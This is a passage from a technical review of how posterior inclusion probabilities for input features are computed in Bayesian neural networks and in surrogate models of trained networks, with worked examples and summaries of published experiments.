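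ARD also tends to overstate inputs with nonlinear effects, because λ_j reflects how sharply the function bends as well as how much it changes. For example, with tanh hidden units, both 10 × tanh(0.1x) and tanh(3x) go from about −1 to about 1 as x goes from −1 to 1. The first is almost a straight line with a first-layer weight of 0.1, while the second is a steep S-shaped curve with a weight of 3. The squared weights differ by a factor of 900, although the two effects cover the same range.

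### Inputs, weights or hidden nodes

Cui, Havulinna and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Bayesian Neural Network Priors for Weak Signals*, add an indicator to the ARD prior. The weight from input j to hidden node k becomes

w_jk = σ λ_j γ_j b_jk,

where b_jk has a standard normal prior and σ is a scale for the whole layer. All the weights leaving input j share γ_j, so setting it to zero removes the input completely. The posterior probability that γ_j = 1 is the input's PIP, with no further calculation.

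Cui and colleagues' prior on the indicators generalises the one that follows from Scott and Berger's uniform prior on θ. Sets of the same size still get equal probability, but the analyst can choose any distribution over sizes, such as a uniform one from 0 to 30 relevant inputs. They tested that choice on 400 coefficients, 20 of them nonzero. In heavy noise and with strong signals, it estimated the coefficients more accurately than independent indicators with the correct θ of 0.05. The test used a linear model, so it supports the prior but doesn't show how well the PIPs work in a deep network.

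*Adaptive Variational Bayesian Inference for Sparse Deep Neural Network* (Bai, Song and Cheng, 2019) uses a finer scheme, with one indicator per weight. This can remove far more of the network, but it removes an input only when every path from that input to the output is broken. Suppose an input has 100 outgoing weights with independent indicators, each with a prior probability of 0.05 of being on. The prior probability that at least one is on is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994. A prior under which most weights are off can therefore still make each input almost certain to be connected to the first hidden layer. To lower that probability to one half, the analyst would have to set the weight-level probability to about 0.007.

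The same arithmetic applies after training. If each of the 100 weights has an inclusion probability of 0.01, the median probability model drops all of them, yet there is a 0.63 probability that at least one is on.

*Neural Feature Governance* by Ekwe, Shako and Fokoué (2026) puts the indicators on hidden nodes, in a method called Neural Atom Prevalence. Switching a node off sets its bias and all its incoming weights to zero. The method then finds the most probable number of active nodes in each layer and keeps that many of the most probable nodes. If ten nodes each have an inclusion probability of 0.4, the median probability model would keep none, whereas this rule keeps four. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method cut the active nodes to as few as 8% of the original.

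Selecting hidden nodes gives no posterior inclusion probability (PIP) for an input, because the input layer stays fixed and every surviving node can still use every input. A node's own PIP also doesn't correspond to anything outside the network, because swapping two hidden nodes, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged.

### Training weights and indicators together

Even a small network with 1,544 weights has 2¹⁵⁴⁴ possible on/off patterns, so most of these methods use variational approximation. A common version with a point-mass spike stores three numbers for each weight: the probability a that it is on, and the mean m and standard deviation s of its value when it is on. The approximation usually treats each weight and its indicator as independent of all the others, which is a particular problem when inputs are correlated.

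Training adjusts the three numbers to maximise

(average log-likelihood of the data) − (sum of the costs of all the weights),

where the average is over networks drawn from the approximation. The cost of a weight measures how far its approximate posterior has moved from its prior. With slab standard deviation τ, it is

a log(a/θ) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − θ)) + a [log(τ/s) + (m² + s²)/(2τ²) − ½].

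When m = 0.5, s = 0.1, τ = 1 and the prior inclusion probability θ is 0.5, the KL penalty is 1.93 higher if the weight is certainly on than if it is certainly off. Lowering θ to 0.05 increases this difference to 4.88. The learned inclusion probability a falls below one half if keeping the weight raises the average log-likelihood by less than the difference in penalty.

Each training step draws a network, computes its predictions, and uses the gradient of the objective to update the three numbers. The program computes each weight value as w = m + sε, where ε is a standard normal draw. A small change in m or s makes a small change in w, so the gradient exists. An on/off draw has no such gradient because, as its probability changes, the result stays at 0 or 1 until it jumps to the other value.

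Ekwe and colleagues replace the on/off draw with a value between 0 and 1, using a method called Gumbel-Softmax. For a uniform random number u, the soft indicator is

sigmoid([log(a/(1 − a)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / T),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and they set the temperature T to 0.5. With a = 0.9, a draw of u = 0.3 gives 0.94 and a draw of u = 0.05 gives 0.18. The result changes smoothly with a, but the node is never completely off during training.

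Another method draws the total input to each node from a normal distribution instead of sampling the individual indicators. If x_k is the input that weight k multiplies, the total has mean Σ x_k a_k m_k and variance Σ x_k² [a_k(m_k² + s_k²) − a_k² m_k²]. Both are smooth in a_k. The normal approximation is good when many weights contribute but poor when few do. For example, a node with a single incoming weight that is included half the time receives either zero or a value near m_k x_k, but the normal distribution peaks halfway between them.

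The prior can also make the inclusion probabilities useless as a measure of uncertainty. Bai and colleagues fix the number of active weights in advance. They point out that if the approximation treats the indicators as independent, every fitted inclusion probability must be 0 or 1, because any other value would give some probability to networks with a different number of active weights.

### Input-skip networks

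In an ordinary network, even an input with a simple linear effect has to pass through every hidden layer. *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that also connects the inputs directly to every hidden layer and to the output, and gives each weight its own inclusion indicator. If the true relationship is linear, training can switch off all the hidden layers and keep only the direct connections from the inputs to the output.

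After training, only the weights whose inclusion probability exceeds one half are kept. An input counts as included if at least one active path, an unbroken chain of surviving weights, connects it to the output. This gives a yes or no for each trained network, not a posterior inclusion probability (PIP). The reported "inclusion rates" appear to be the share of ten training runs in which the input was included. An analyst could estimate an input's PIP by drawing many sets of indicators from the fitted approximation and calculating the share of draws in which that input has an active path.

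The first experiment simulated four inputs, of which only x_1 and x_2 affected a yes/no outcome, and raised the correlation between x_3 and x_1 to as high as about 0.99. The starting network had four hidden layers and 1,544 weights, and was trained on 64,000 observations. At correlations up to about 0.71, the basic version kept exactly two weights, one each for x_1 and x_2, and classified 99.9% of new cases correctly. At 0.99, it also kept x_3 in every run. A second version, which allows some dependence among the weights in a layer, already kept x_3 in every run at 0.71. Neither version ever kept the irrelevant, independent input x_4.

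The results were similar with squares and a product of x_1 and x_2 added. The basic version kept a median of 45 to 61 weights and classified more than 99% of cases correctly, compared with about 56% for a linear model with indicators. It again dropped x_3 at correlations up to 0.71 and kept it at 0.99. At 0.99, the linear model kept x_1 in half the runs and x_3 in the other half. Because each run gave a definite answer, this arbitrary choice could be detected only by repeating the training.

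The table gives the median results of the basic version on real data, alongside the linear model with indicators.

| Data set | Weights at start | Weights kept | Result | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5,580 | 4 | 96.5% correct | 98.2% correct |
| Age of abalone (in shell rings) | 43,809 | 24.5 | Typical error 2.08 | Typical error 2.24 |
| Mouse proteins, eight classes | 62,216 | 140 | 99.1% correct | 96.8% correct |
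| Facial expressions, three classes | 969,112 | 24 | 59.5% correct | 60.4% correct |
| MNIST digits | 1,314,640 | 1,157.5 | 96.5% correct | 91.9% correct |

The breast cancer network kept only direct connections to its single output, so its four remaining weights correspond to four of the 30 inputs. The test set had 57 cases, so the gap between 96.5% and 98.2% is one case. On MNIST, the version with dependent weights did slightly better than the basic one, classifying 96.7% of images correctly with about 887 weights.

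The facial-expression result shows that an input can be useful even if such a network excludes it. With 24 weights, the network can use at most 24 of the 2,304 pixels. A Bayesian network with a different sparsity prior kept about 3,370 weights and classified 68.4% of the faces correctly, so the discarded pixels must have contained useful information.

Høyheim and colleagues also found that the result depends on the starting values. Networks that begin training with most weights on tend to keep more of them and predict more accurately than networks that begin with most weights off. An exact PIP would not depend on the starting values.

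These networks can also measure the size of an effect, which active paths don't. If the hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone, the network is exactly linear in a small region around almost any observation. The gradient there gives each input's slope, and drawing weights from the approximate posterior gives an interval around it. In the abalone network, the slope for the weight of the shucked meat differed among the three animals examined. These slopes describe how the trained network responds to small changes in its inputs, so they are closer to measuring reliance than inclusion probabilities are.

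### A closed-form update for each weight

Saha, Liu and Liang (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use George and McCulloch's two-normal prior, with spike variance v₀ and slab variance v₁, without drawing indicators. The prediction depends only on the weights, so the indicators affect the prior but not the likelihood.

Their approximation gives each weight a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and separately gives its indicator a probability p of being 1. Let M = m² + s², the average squared value of the weight. The part of the cost that involves p is

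p [M/(2v₁) + ½ log v₁ + log(p/θ)] + (1 − p) [M/(2v₀) + ½ log v₀ + log((1 − p)/(1 − θ))].

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(θ/(1 − θ)) − ½ log(v₁/v₀) + (M/2)(1/v₀ − 1/v₁).

Training alternates between a gradient step for m and s and this formula for p.

With a spike standard deviation of 0.1, a slab standard deviation of 1 and θ = ½, the right-hand side is −2.30 + 49.5M. A weight with M = 0.01 has p = 0.14, and one with M = 0.1 has p = 0.93. p passes ½ at M = 0.047, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.22. This weight matches the δ of the two-normal prior with these variances.

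Saha and colleagues note that p falls to zero as the slab widens, a case of Lindley's paradox. For M = 0.1, p drops from 0.93 to 0.60 when the slab's standard deviation is 10, and to 0.13 when it is 100.

Another problem is that M combines the size of a weight with uncertainty about it. If a weight has no effect on the predictions, the data contain no information about it, so its exact PIP equals θ, or 0.5. With the variances above and m = 0, the updates instead settle near p = 0.15 if s starts below about 0.3, and near p = 1 if s starts above that.

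M works well for pruning, though. Saha and colleagues compared it with an earlier rule that ranks weights by their mean relative to their standard deviation. With 98% of the weights removed from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the error rate was 33.9% using M and 42.8% using the earlier rule. However, the ranking doesn't show how many weights can be removed before the error rises. Removing the lowest-ranked half left the error unchanged on several regression data sets but more than doubled it, from 4.00 to 8.77, on data from a power plant.

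### Why a product of path probabilities is not a PIP

Saha and colleagues score a whole input by multiplying the values of p along each path from the input to the output, then averaging these products over all the paths. They call this average ψ.

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ten nodes, and every weight from those nodes to the output is certainly on. Input A has one outgoing weight with p = 1 and nine with p = 0. Input B has ten outgoing weights with p = 0.1. Both inputs have ψ = 0.1, but input A is certainly connected to the output, while input B is connected with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The average therefore doesn't give the probability that the network uses the input. It also tends to shrink as layers are added, because each path's probability is then a product of more terms.

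Because ψ can become very small, Saha and colleagues usually rescale it so that the lowest-scoring input gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The rescaled score, φ, can only rank inputs, because one input would get a score of 1 even in a data set of pure noise.

They tested the scores in three simulated experiments, each with 2,000 observations:

- **Experiment 1** had two inputs and the outcome (1 − α)x_1 + αx_2 plus noise. As α went from 0 to 1, the score ψ of x_2 rose almost in a straight line with the share of the outcome that x_2 accounted for, and the score of x_1 fell.
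- **Experiment 2** had many inputs with steadily increasing coefficients. The correlation between φ and the true coefficients was between 0.90 and 0.95, for both a linear and a strongly curved relationship.
- **Experiment 3** made only some inputs active, kept the 20% with the highest φ, and trained a smaller network on those. When about 20% were active, the method classified about 90% of inputs correctly as active or inactive, and the smaller network usually predicted new data better than the full one.

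With 20 active inputs out of 100, the 90% accuracy is only 10 percentage points better than calling every input inactive. It means finding about 15 of the active inputs and wrongly keeping about five others. Accuracy fell when many more than 20% of inputs were active, although choosing the cutoff by cross-validation (testing each candidate cutoff on data left out of training) kept it above 80%.

Saha and colleagues drew every input independently in all three experiments. The results therefore show that φ can rank unrelated inputs by the size of their effects, but not how it behaves when one input can replace another.

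### Inclusion probabilities from first-layer weights

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) again use one indicator per input in *Sparse Bayesian Deep Functional Learning with Structured Region Selection*. They want to find which stretches of a curve, such as a heart recording, predict an outcome. They summarise each curve by a set of features, each covering a short stretch, and give all the first-layer weights of a feature a shared indicator with a two-normal prior.

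They don't approximate the whole posterior. They train a single network by searching for the most probable weights, then calculate each feature's PIP as if those weights were the true ones. If the feature has L first-layer weights whose squares add up to N, this plug-in PIP, q, satisfies

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(θ/(1 − θ)) − (L/2) log(v₁/v₀) + (N/2)(1/v₀ − 1/v₁).

Because q always rises with N, keeping features with q above one half is the same as setting a cutoff on the size of their first-layer weights.

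This formula is the same as in Saha and colleagues' method, except that it adds the evidence from all L weights, so q changes very abruptly with the average squared weight. With the same variances as before, θ = ½ and L = 20, q is 0.002 when the average squared weight is 0.04 and 0.97 when it is 0.05. A plug-in PIP close to 0 or 1 therefore doesn't indicate strong evidence. Zhu and colleagues treat these values as approximate selection scores.

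The plug-in PIP depends on one particular trained network, but it doesn't measure how much that network relies on a feature. In a ReLU network, halving a hidden node's bias and incoming weights and doubling its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Doing this to every node in the first hidden layer would reduce an average squared weight of 0.10 to 0.025, and with L = 20 the PIP would fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The prior favours some of these equivalent networks over others, so which one training produces isn't random, but they all compute the same function.

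On heart recordings, Zhu and colleagues' method predicted the duration of the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, more accurately than five other methods. The selected region covered the whole interval they had marked as relevant, but 54% of the region lay outside that interval. When the method predicted the water content of meat from its absorption of near-infrared light, 80% of the selected region lay outside the expected water band. Some PIPs outside that band were high near a wavelength associated with fat, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because water and fat content are closely related.

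### What consistency theory proves

A selection method is consistent if its probability of picking exactly the right features approaches 1 as the number of observations grows. Zhu and colleagues prove this for their plug-in PIPs, showing that the largest gap between any PIP and its correct value, 0 or 1, shrinks to zero.

Among other conditions, the proof requires the true effect to be smooth and mostly strong enough to detect, and θ to shrink as the number of features grows. The most important condition for interpreting PIPs is that any network that predicts almost as well as the truth must use the same features. Zhu and colleagues state that this condition excludes cases where correlated features can replace one another, and that it is harder to verify when neighbouring parts of a curve are highly correlated.

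In the greenhouse, the second thermometer adds little information to the first. Enough data would separate their readings, but the theorem guarantees little for samples of ordinary size. If the readings were identical, the condition would fail however much data the engineers collected.

Other theorems cover prediction but not selection. Bai and colleagues prove that their approximate posterior concentrates on networks that compute nearly the right function, assuming independent, uniformly distributed inputs. Ekwe and colleagues cite a similar result for node indicators. Many patterns of zeros can produce the same function, so these results don't guarantee that any weight's or node's inclusion probability tends to the right value. Bai and colleagues' theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible approximation, but gradient methods can stop at a worse one.

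### Which network the probabilities describe

All these methods train a new network. The variational methods produce a distribution over networks, and an input's posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is the probability, under that distribution, that the input is connected to the output. It depends on the prior, the architecture and how the training went, as well as the data.

If an engineer deploys the pruned network and an input has no active path to the output, changing that input cannot change the output, so the network's reliance on it is exactly zero.

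None of this applies to an ordinary network that is already trained. An input-skip network trained on the greenhouse data might keep both thermometers, as it did with x_1 and x_3 in the simulations, but network A would still not use the second one.

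## How can inclusion probabilities be computed for a network that is already trained?

An analyst can compute inclusion probabilities for a trained network by choosing inputs, recording the network's output for each one, and fitting a spike-and-slab model to these input-output pairs. The fitted model is a surrogate, a simpler model that describes the network. Its posterior inclusion probabilities (PIPs) are based on the network's outputs rather than real outcomes, so two networks that predict equally well can get different PIPs.

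### The query-and-fit procedure

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that many surrogate methods share: sample some inputs, query the network, optionally weight each input by its closeness to a case of interest, and fit a simple model. Adding inclusion indicators to the simple model gives the following full procedure.

1. Choose the output to explain. For a classifier, the log-odds of a class are often easier to approximate than its probability, which flattens out near 0 and 1.
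2. Choose a distribution of inputs. A global explanation needs one that covers the whole range of the data, and a local explanation needs one that covers the neighbourhood of a single row x₀.
3. Draw N inputs z_1, …, z_N, run the network on each one and record the output f(z_i). The true outcomes play no part.
4. For a local explanation, give each input a weight π(z_i) that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance from x₀ grows.
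5. Fit f(z_i) = α + γ_1β_1z_i1 + … + γ_pβ_pz_ip + e_i, or a more flexible model, with a spike-and-slab prior. In the local version, the error e_i has variance σ²/π(z_i), so distant inputs count for less.
6. Compute the posterior distribution of the indicators and add up the PIPs in the usual way.
7. Query the network at new inputs and check how much of the variation in its output the surrogate reproduces. If the answer is 30%, the PIPs describe only that 30%.

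The size of the neighbourhood can reverse the sign of a feature's coefficient in a local explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then fitted logistic regressions to 2,000 queries from circles of different sizes around one point. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones, so it passes through zero at some size in between. A linear surrogate fitted at that size would give the feature a low PIP, even though the network uses it.

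### Computer experiments and the inert input

Engineers have a similar problem with computer experiments, in which they run a slow simulation at a limited number of settings and want to know which settings matter. Like a trained network, the simulation usually gives the same output every time for the same input. The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts the output at a new input from the outputs at nearby inputs and can reproduce every recorded output exactly. A common version assumes that the outputs at inputs x and x′ have correlation

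exp(−κ_1(x_1 − x_1′)² − … − κ_p(x_p − x_p′)²).

If κ_j is zero, input j has no effect. The larger κ_j is, the faster the output can change with that input. If two inputs differ only by 1 in feature j, the correlation between their outputs is 0.90 when κ_j = 0.1 and 0.007 when κ_j = 5.

In 2006, Crystal Linkletter and colleagues put a spike-and-slab prior on these correlation parameters, with a point-mass spike at the value that means no effect. They also added an inert input, a column of made-up values that the simulation never receives. Xiao, Ning and Qin (2024), in *Bayesian Variable Selection via Hierarchical Gaussian Process Model in Computer Experiments*, tested the method in this form:

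1. Add a column of random values to the table of inputs.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the columns and record the posterior median of the inert input's correlation parameter.
3. Repeat this with a new random column each time, for example 100 times, to see how large the median can be when an input has no effect.
4. Keep a real input if its own posterior median lies beyond a chosen cutoff in that distribution, such as the top 10%.

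Linkletter and colleagues' method uses an inert input as a baseline for noise, but it compares medians instead of PIPs. An analyst could do the same with PIPs by adding a random column to the surrogate's inputs but not to the network's. If the random column gets a PIP of 0.4, a PIP of 0.4 for a real feature is little evidence that the network relies on that feature.

Later tests of the inert input gave very different results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Indicator-based Bayesian Variable Selection for Gaussian Process Models in Computer Experiments*, tested a variant on 15 simulated runs with five inputs, three of them active. It found every active input in all 50 repetitions of each of five settings. It kept none of the inactive inputs in three settings, and 4% and 12% of them in the other two.

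Xiao and colleagues tested the inert-input method on 54 runs of a noise-free function, sin(x_1) + sin(5x_2), with ten inputs. The method always found both active inputs, but it also kept 83%, 47% and 22% of the inactive ones at cutoffs of 5%, 10% and 15%. If the inert input resembled the inactive inputs, these rates would be close to the cutoffs and would rise with them. However, they ran this method's sampler for only 600 steps, compared with 6,000 for their own method, so the poor result may come from how they ran the method and not from the inert input itself.

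Xiao and colleagues also tested both methods on a standard formula for the flow of water through a borehole. The inert-input method kept three or four of the eight inputs. Their own method kept one or two, which they count as a success, but it never kept the water level in the upper aquifer, which has a substantial effect on the flow. The flow is proportional to the difference between the water levels in the upper and lower aquifers. With the lower level at 760 metres, raising the upper level across its range, from 990 to 1,100 metres, increases the flow by 48%.

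### Indicators for Gaussian processes after 2006

Zhang and colleagues' own method gives each input one indicator for both its straight-line trend across the whole range and the local changes described by the correlation parameter. It uses a point-mass spike for both effects and keeps inputs with a posterior inclusion probability of at least one half. In one setting with five inputs, increasing the number of runs from 5 to 15 raised the share of active inputs kept from 91% to 100% and lowered the share of inactive inputs kept from 21% to 1%. With 20 inputs and 200 runs, the method kept 91% of the active inputs and 5% of the inactive ones.

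They also applied it to a simulation of the seal between an engine's block and head, with eight inputs and 27 runs. Four inputs had PIPs above one half in most of the fits. One of them appeared to affect only the straight-line trend, so a method that uses only the correlation parameters might have missed it.

Sampling the indicators can be slow when there are many inputs. An earlier sampler took 10,224 seconds, or nearly three hours, on a problem with 100 observations and 1,000 inputs, of which six were active. Hugh Dance and Brooks Paige replaced sampling with a variational approximation in *Fast and Scalable Spike and Slab Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Gaussian Processes*. Their method took between 8 and 20 seconds on average and was almost as accurate, although they could compare it with only one published run of the sampler. They also tested it on a million observations of 100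 inputs, a useful scale for networks that can answer queries quickly.

Dance and Paige use a two-normal prior, and their PIPs depend heavily on the width of the spike. They simulated 100 inputs, five of them relevant, so the average PIP should be about 0.05. The table shows the results as they narrowed the spike and scaled the slab in proportion.

| Standard deviation of the spike | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.001 |
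|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average PIP | 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 1 |

The prior inclusion probability θ affects the PIP much less than the width of the spike does. In one example, raising θ from 0.001 to 0.999 lowers the parameter size at which a PIP passes one half from 0.057 to 0.021. Making the spike ten times narrower lowers that size by a factor of ten.

Dance and Paige's remedy is to fit 11 models with different spike widths and average their posterior inclusion probabilities, weighting each model by how well it predicts each observation from the others. This raised the selection score from 0.82 to 0.98, where 1 means perfect selection. An analyst could fit the same models to a network's outputs, but Dance and Paige tested them only on ordinary data.

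### LIME and its Bayesian versions

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is one of the most popular local surrogate methods. It makes random changes to one input, queries the model and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. For an image, the features are usually patches of neighbouring pixels, each either shown or hidden.

Running LIME twice on the same prediction can give noticeably different explanations because each run uses different random changes to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) measures this by running LIME many times and counting how often it selects each feature. This frequency differs from a PIP because it describes how much the selection varies across sets of queries, while a PIP describes the uncertainty that remains after a single set.

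*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME, which gives each coefficient a normal prior centred on zero and reports an interval for it. BayesLIME doesn't produce posterior inclusion probabilities because it has no spike or inclusion indicators, so every feature is always in the model.

The intervals provide a way to choose the number of queries. Suppose each feature is on in half of the queries, and the analyst wants a 95% interval that extends a distance W on either side of the estimate. The total number of queries needed is about

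N = 4s² / [π̄ (W/1.96)²],

where s² is the surrogate's weighted average squared error and π̄ is the average weight of the queries. The 4 appears because a feature that is on half the time has a variance of one quarter. With s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.05, N is about 123, and halving W quadruples it. For images of the digit 4, the estimated number of additional queries ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the higher levels of certainty.

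Slack and colleagues found that 95% intervals from 100 queries contained the coefficient estimated from 10,000 queries in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the data. The target was the best linear fit, so this test shows that the intervals reflect the limited number of queries, but not that a linear fit describes the model well. The analyst must also be able to make new queries. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) tested BayesLIME without new queries and found coverage of at most 80% unless the intervals were impractically wide.

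Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, keep the normal prior but choose the queries more carefully. Their method, EAGLE, starts with 10 queries near the case of interest. It then repeatedly generates 1,000 candidates and queries the ten with the highest values of

π(z) × zᵀVz,

where V is, up to scale, the posterior covariance matrix of the coefficients. The term zᵀVz is large where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain, and π(z) favours candidates close to the case. BayesLIME also has a rule that favours uncertain predictions, but it ignores closeness when comparing candidates.

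They tested EAGLE on six data sets, with 50 cases from each and up to 500 queries per case. To measure stability, they compared the top five features from repeated runs, using the same overlap score as Bauer and Baranowski. On this score, two lists that share four of their five features get 0.67. EAGLE averaged between 0.78 and 0.86 across the data sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for BayesLIME. Other methods were more stable than EAGLE on two of the six data sets.

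EAGLE also needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce the uncertainty about the coefficients as much as BayesLIME did with 500. EAGLE selects queries specifically to reduce this uncertainty, so the stability scores are a more independent test. They still do not measure accuracy, because a surrogate can pick the same wrong features every time. On data about criminal defendants, an explanation with 500 queries took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.1 with LIME.

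Replacing the normal prior with a spike-and-slab prior would produce local PIPs, and the rest of the procedure could stay much the same. An image divided into 20 patches has about a million possible models, few enough to list. But the best queries might change. Under the normal prior, V depends on the inputs queried but not on the network's outputs, so EAGLE would choose the same queries for any network given the same starting inputs and candidates. With a spike-and-slab prior, the outputs also affect which features remain uncertain, so further queries could focus on those features.

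### On/off masks for a frozen network

An analyst can also put the indicators on the network's own inputs, without fitting a surrogate. Each input gets a mask that is on or off, and the network's weights stay frozen. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* (2017) starts with a probability of 0.5 that each input is off. It then adjusts these probabilities to keep the predictions accurate while switching inputs off wherever possible. To do this, it uses a smooth approximation to the on/off draw, like the one in Ekwe and colleagues' method. The highest-ranked inputs are those that are most often on.

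These probabilities look like PIPs, but a penalty on the number of active inputs is not enough to make them so. Suppose training minimises

(average prediction loss) + c × (sum of the on-probabilities),

where c is a positive constant and the masks are independent. If all the other on-probabilities stay fixed, this expression is a straight-line function of the remaining one. A straight line reaches its minimum at one end, so the best on-probability is 0 or 1 however weak the evidence is. An intermediate value may just mean that training stopped early or that the smooth approximation affected the result.

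To turn mask probabilities into PIPs, the analyst needs a prior on the masks and a probability model for the outputs. One simple choice makes the posterior probability of a mask γ proportional to

θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵖ⁻ᵏ × exp(−Σ [f(x_i) − f(γ∘x_i)]² / (2s²)).

Here k is the number of inputs that are on, γ∘x_i is row i with the inputs that are off set to their averages, and s² is the error variance the analyst will tolerate. Summing the posterior probabilities of all masks that include input j gives the probability that the frozen network needs this input to reproduce its own outputs.

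This PIP lacks the Ockham's-razor effect of an ordinary one. A frozen network has no coefficients to average over, so only the prior counts against switching an input on. If the network doesn't use an input, that input's PIP stays at the prior inclusion probability θ instead of falling below it. For example, network A in the greenhouse example outputs the first thermometer's reading. With θ = 0.5 and enough rows, the first thermometer's PIP would be close to 1 and the second's would be exactly 0.5. Under the penalty above, the second thermometer's on-probability would fall to 0.

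The inclusion probabilities also depend on s², because halving it doubles the weight of every difference between the masked and original outputs. The data can't determine s², because the mask with every input on reproduces the outputs exactly.

In an ordinary spike-and-slab regression, the coefficients can adjust when a feature leaves the model. For example, *Mean-field Variational Bayes for Sparse Probit Regression* (2026) puts masks on the coefficients of a model for yes/no outcomes and estimates the masks and coefficients together, so its mask probabilities are approximate PIPs in the usual sense. In a frozen network, the weights stay fixed when a feature is removed. *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) describes ablation as computationally light but unreliable in many settings. That criticism applies to estimating how well a model could predict without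 the feature, but the lack of adjustment is an advantage when measuring what one fixed network relies on.

### The number of queries

Most studies have a limited number of observations, but an analyst can usually run a trained network thousands more times with little effort. Because evidence for a small effect grows with sample size, the number of runs the analyst chooses can determine whether a feature's posterior inclusion probability exceeds one half.

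A network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the surrogate's error comes from network behaviour that the surrogate can't represent, not from random noise. Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of queries grows, BayesLIME's uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero and only the surrogate's bias remains.

For example, suppose that a network computes

x_1 + 0.02x_2 + (x_3² − 1)/√8,

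and the analyst draws the three inputs independently from a standard normal distribution. A linear surrogate can't represent the curve in x_3, which becomes an error with a variance of 0.25. The table shows the PIP of x_2 under a g-prior with g = N and θ = 0.5, ignoring sampling variation.

| Number of queries | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP of x_2 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |

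The network is the same in every column, and x_2 accounts for only about 0.03% of the variance of its output. With a point-mass spike, as the number of queries grows, the PIP of any feature with a nonzero coefficient in the best-fitting surrogate approaches 1 and the PIPs of the others approach 0. The PIP of x_3 would go to 0 here because the surrogate has the wrong form.

Zhang and colleagues saw PIPs close to 0 or 1 in their simulations. The sampled indicators tended to stay at one value, and cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar selections. The lack of noise may not be the only cause, since their algorithm fixes the other parameters at their best values before sampling the indicators.

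With a two-normal prior, more queries make the estimate of the coefficient β more precise, and the PIP instead settles at a value that depends only on β and the prior. For example, with a spike variance of 0.01, a slab variance of 1 and θ = 0.5, the PIP settles at 0.90 for β = 0.3. An intermediate PIP then means that the coefficient is near the size at which the spike and slab densities cross, not that there is too little data.

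In a small test, Xiao and colleagues evaluated the noise-free function (x_1³ + 1)cos(πx_2) at 30 input points, with an unused third feature, and fitted a Gaussian process with a two-normal prior on the square roots of the correlation parameters. The sampler spent 68% of its time at the correct model and 25% at the model with x_2 alone. The posterior inclusion probability of x_1 was between 0.71 and 0.75, even though x_1 clearly affects the function. This is probably because the estimated parameter for x_1 was 0.88, not far above the point where the two normals cross, which is about 0.74 under their recommended settings.

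To keep the PIPs from depending on how many queries were run, an analyst can use a two-normal prior, with δ set to the smallest coefficient that would matter, and add queries until the PIPs stop changing. Calculating the number of queries from a formula is less reliable. Chugh and colleagues prove that the number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features, but their proof assumes that the outputs follow a linear model with random noise, which a trained network's outputs generally don't.

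### The distribution of the queries

The analyst also decides which inputs to query. For LIME, *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) reports that the sampling strategy strongly affects how well the surrogate matches the model's local decision boundary. For PIPs, an important choice is whether the queried inputs should preserve the correlations among the features.

Drawing each feature independently removes collinearity from the queries, apart from chance correlations. This makes the PIPs easier to interpret. Malsiner-Walli and Wagner show that when features are uncorrelated and the noise variance is known, a feature's inclusion probability doesn't depend on which other features are in the model. But independent draws, like ordinary permutation, can produce unrealistic inputs. Sampling whole rows from the data avoids this problem but keeps the collinearity.

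The greenhouse networks show how much the choice can matter. Network A outputs the first thermometer's reading, network B the second, and network C their average. Real readings from the two thermometers have a correlation of 0.999. The table gives the thermometers' PIPs for a linear surrogate with 100 queries, a g-prior with g = 100, and θ = 0.5, assuming the queries have exactly the stated correlation. The networks are exactly linear, so there is no misfit, and the analyst sets the surrogate's error variance.

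| Queries | Error variance | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readings | 0.25 | 1.00, 0.09 | 0.09, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Rows from the data | 0.25 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.62 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Rows from the data | 0.01 | 1.00, 0.09 | 0.09, 1.00 | 0.69, 0.69 |

The thermometers often disagree in independent queries, so these queries quickly show which readings each network uses. When the queries are rows from the data and the error variance is 0.25, the PIPs are not much more informative than the PIP of 0.52 computed for each thermometer from the real outcomes.

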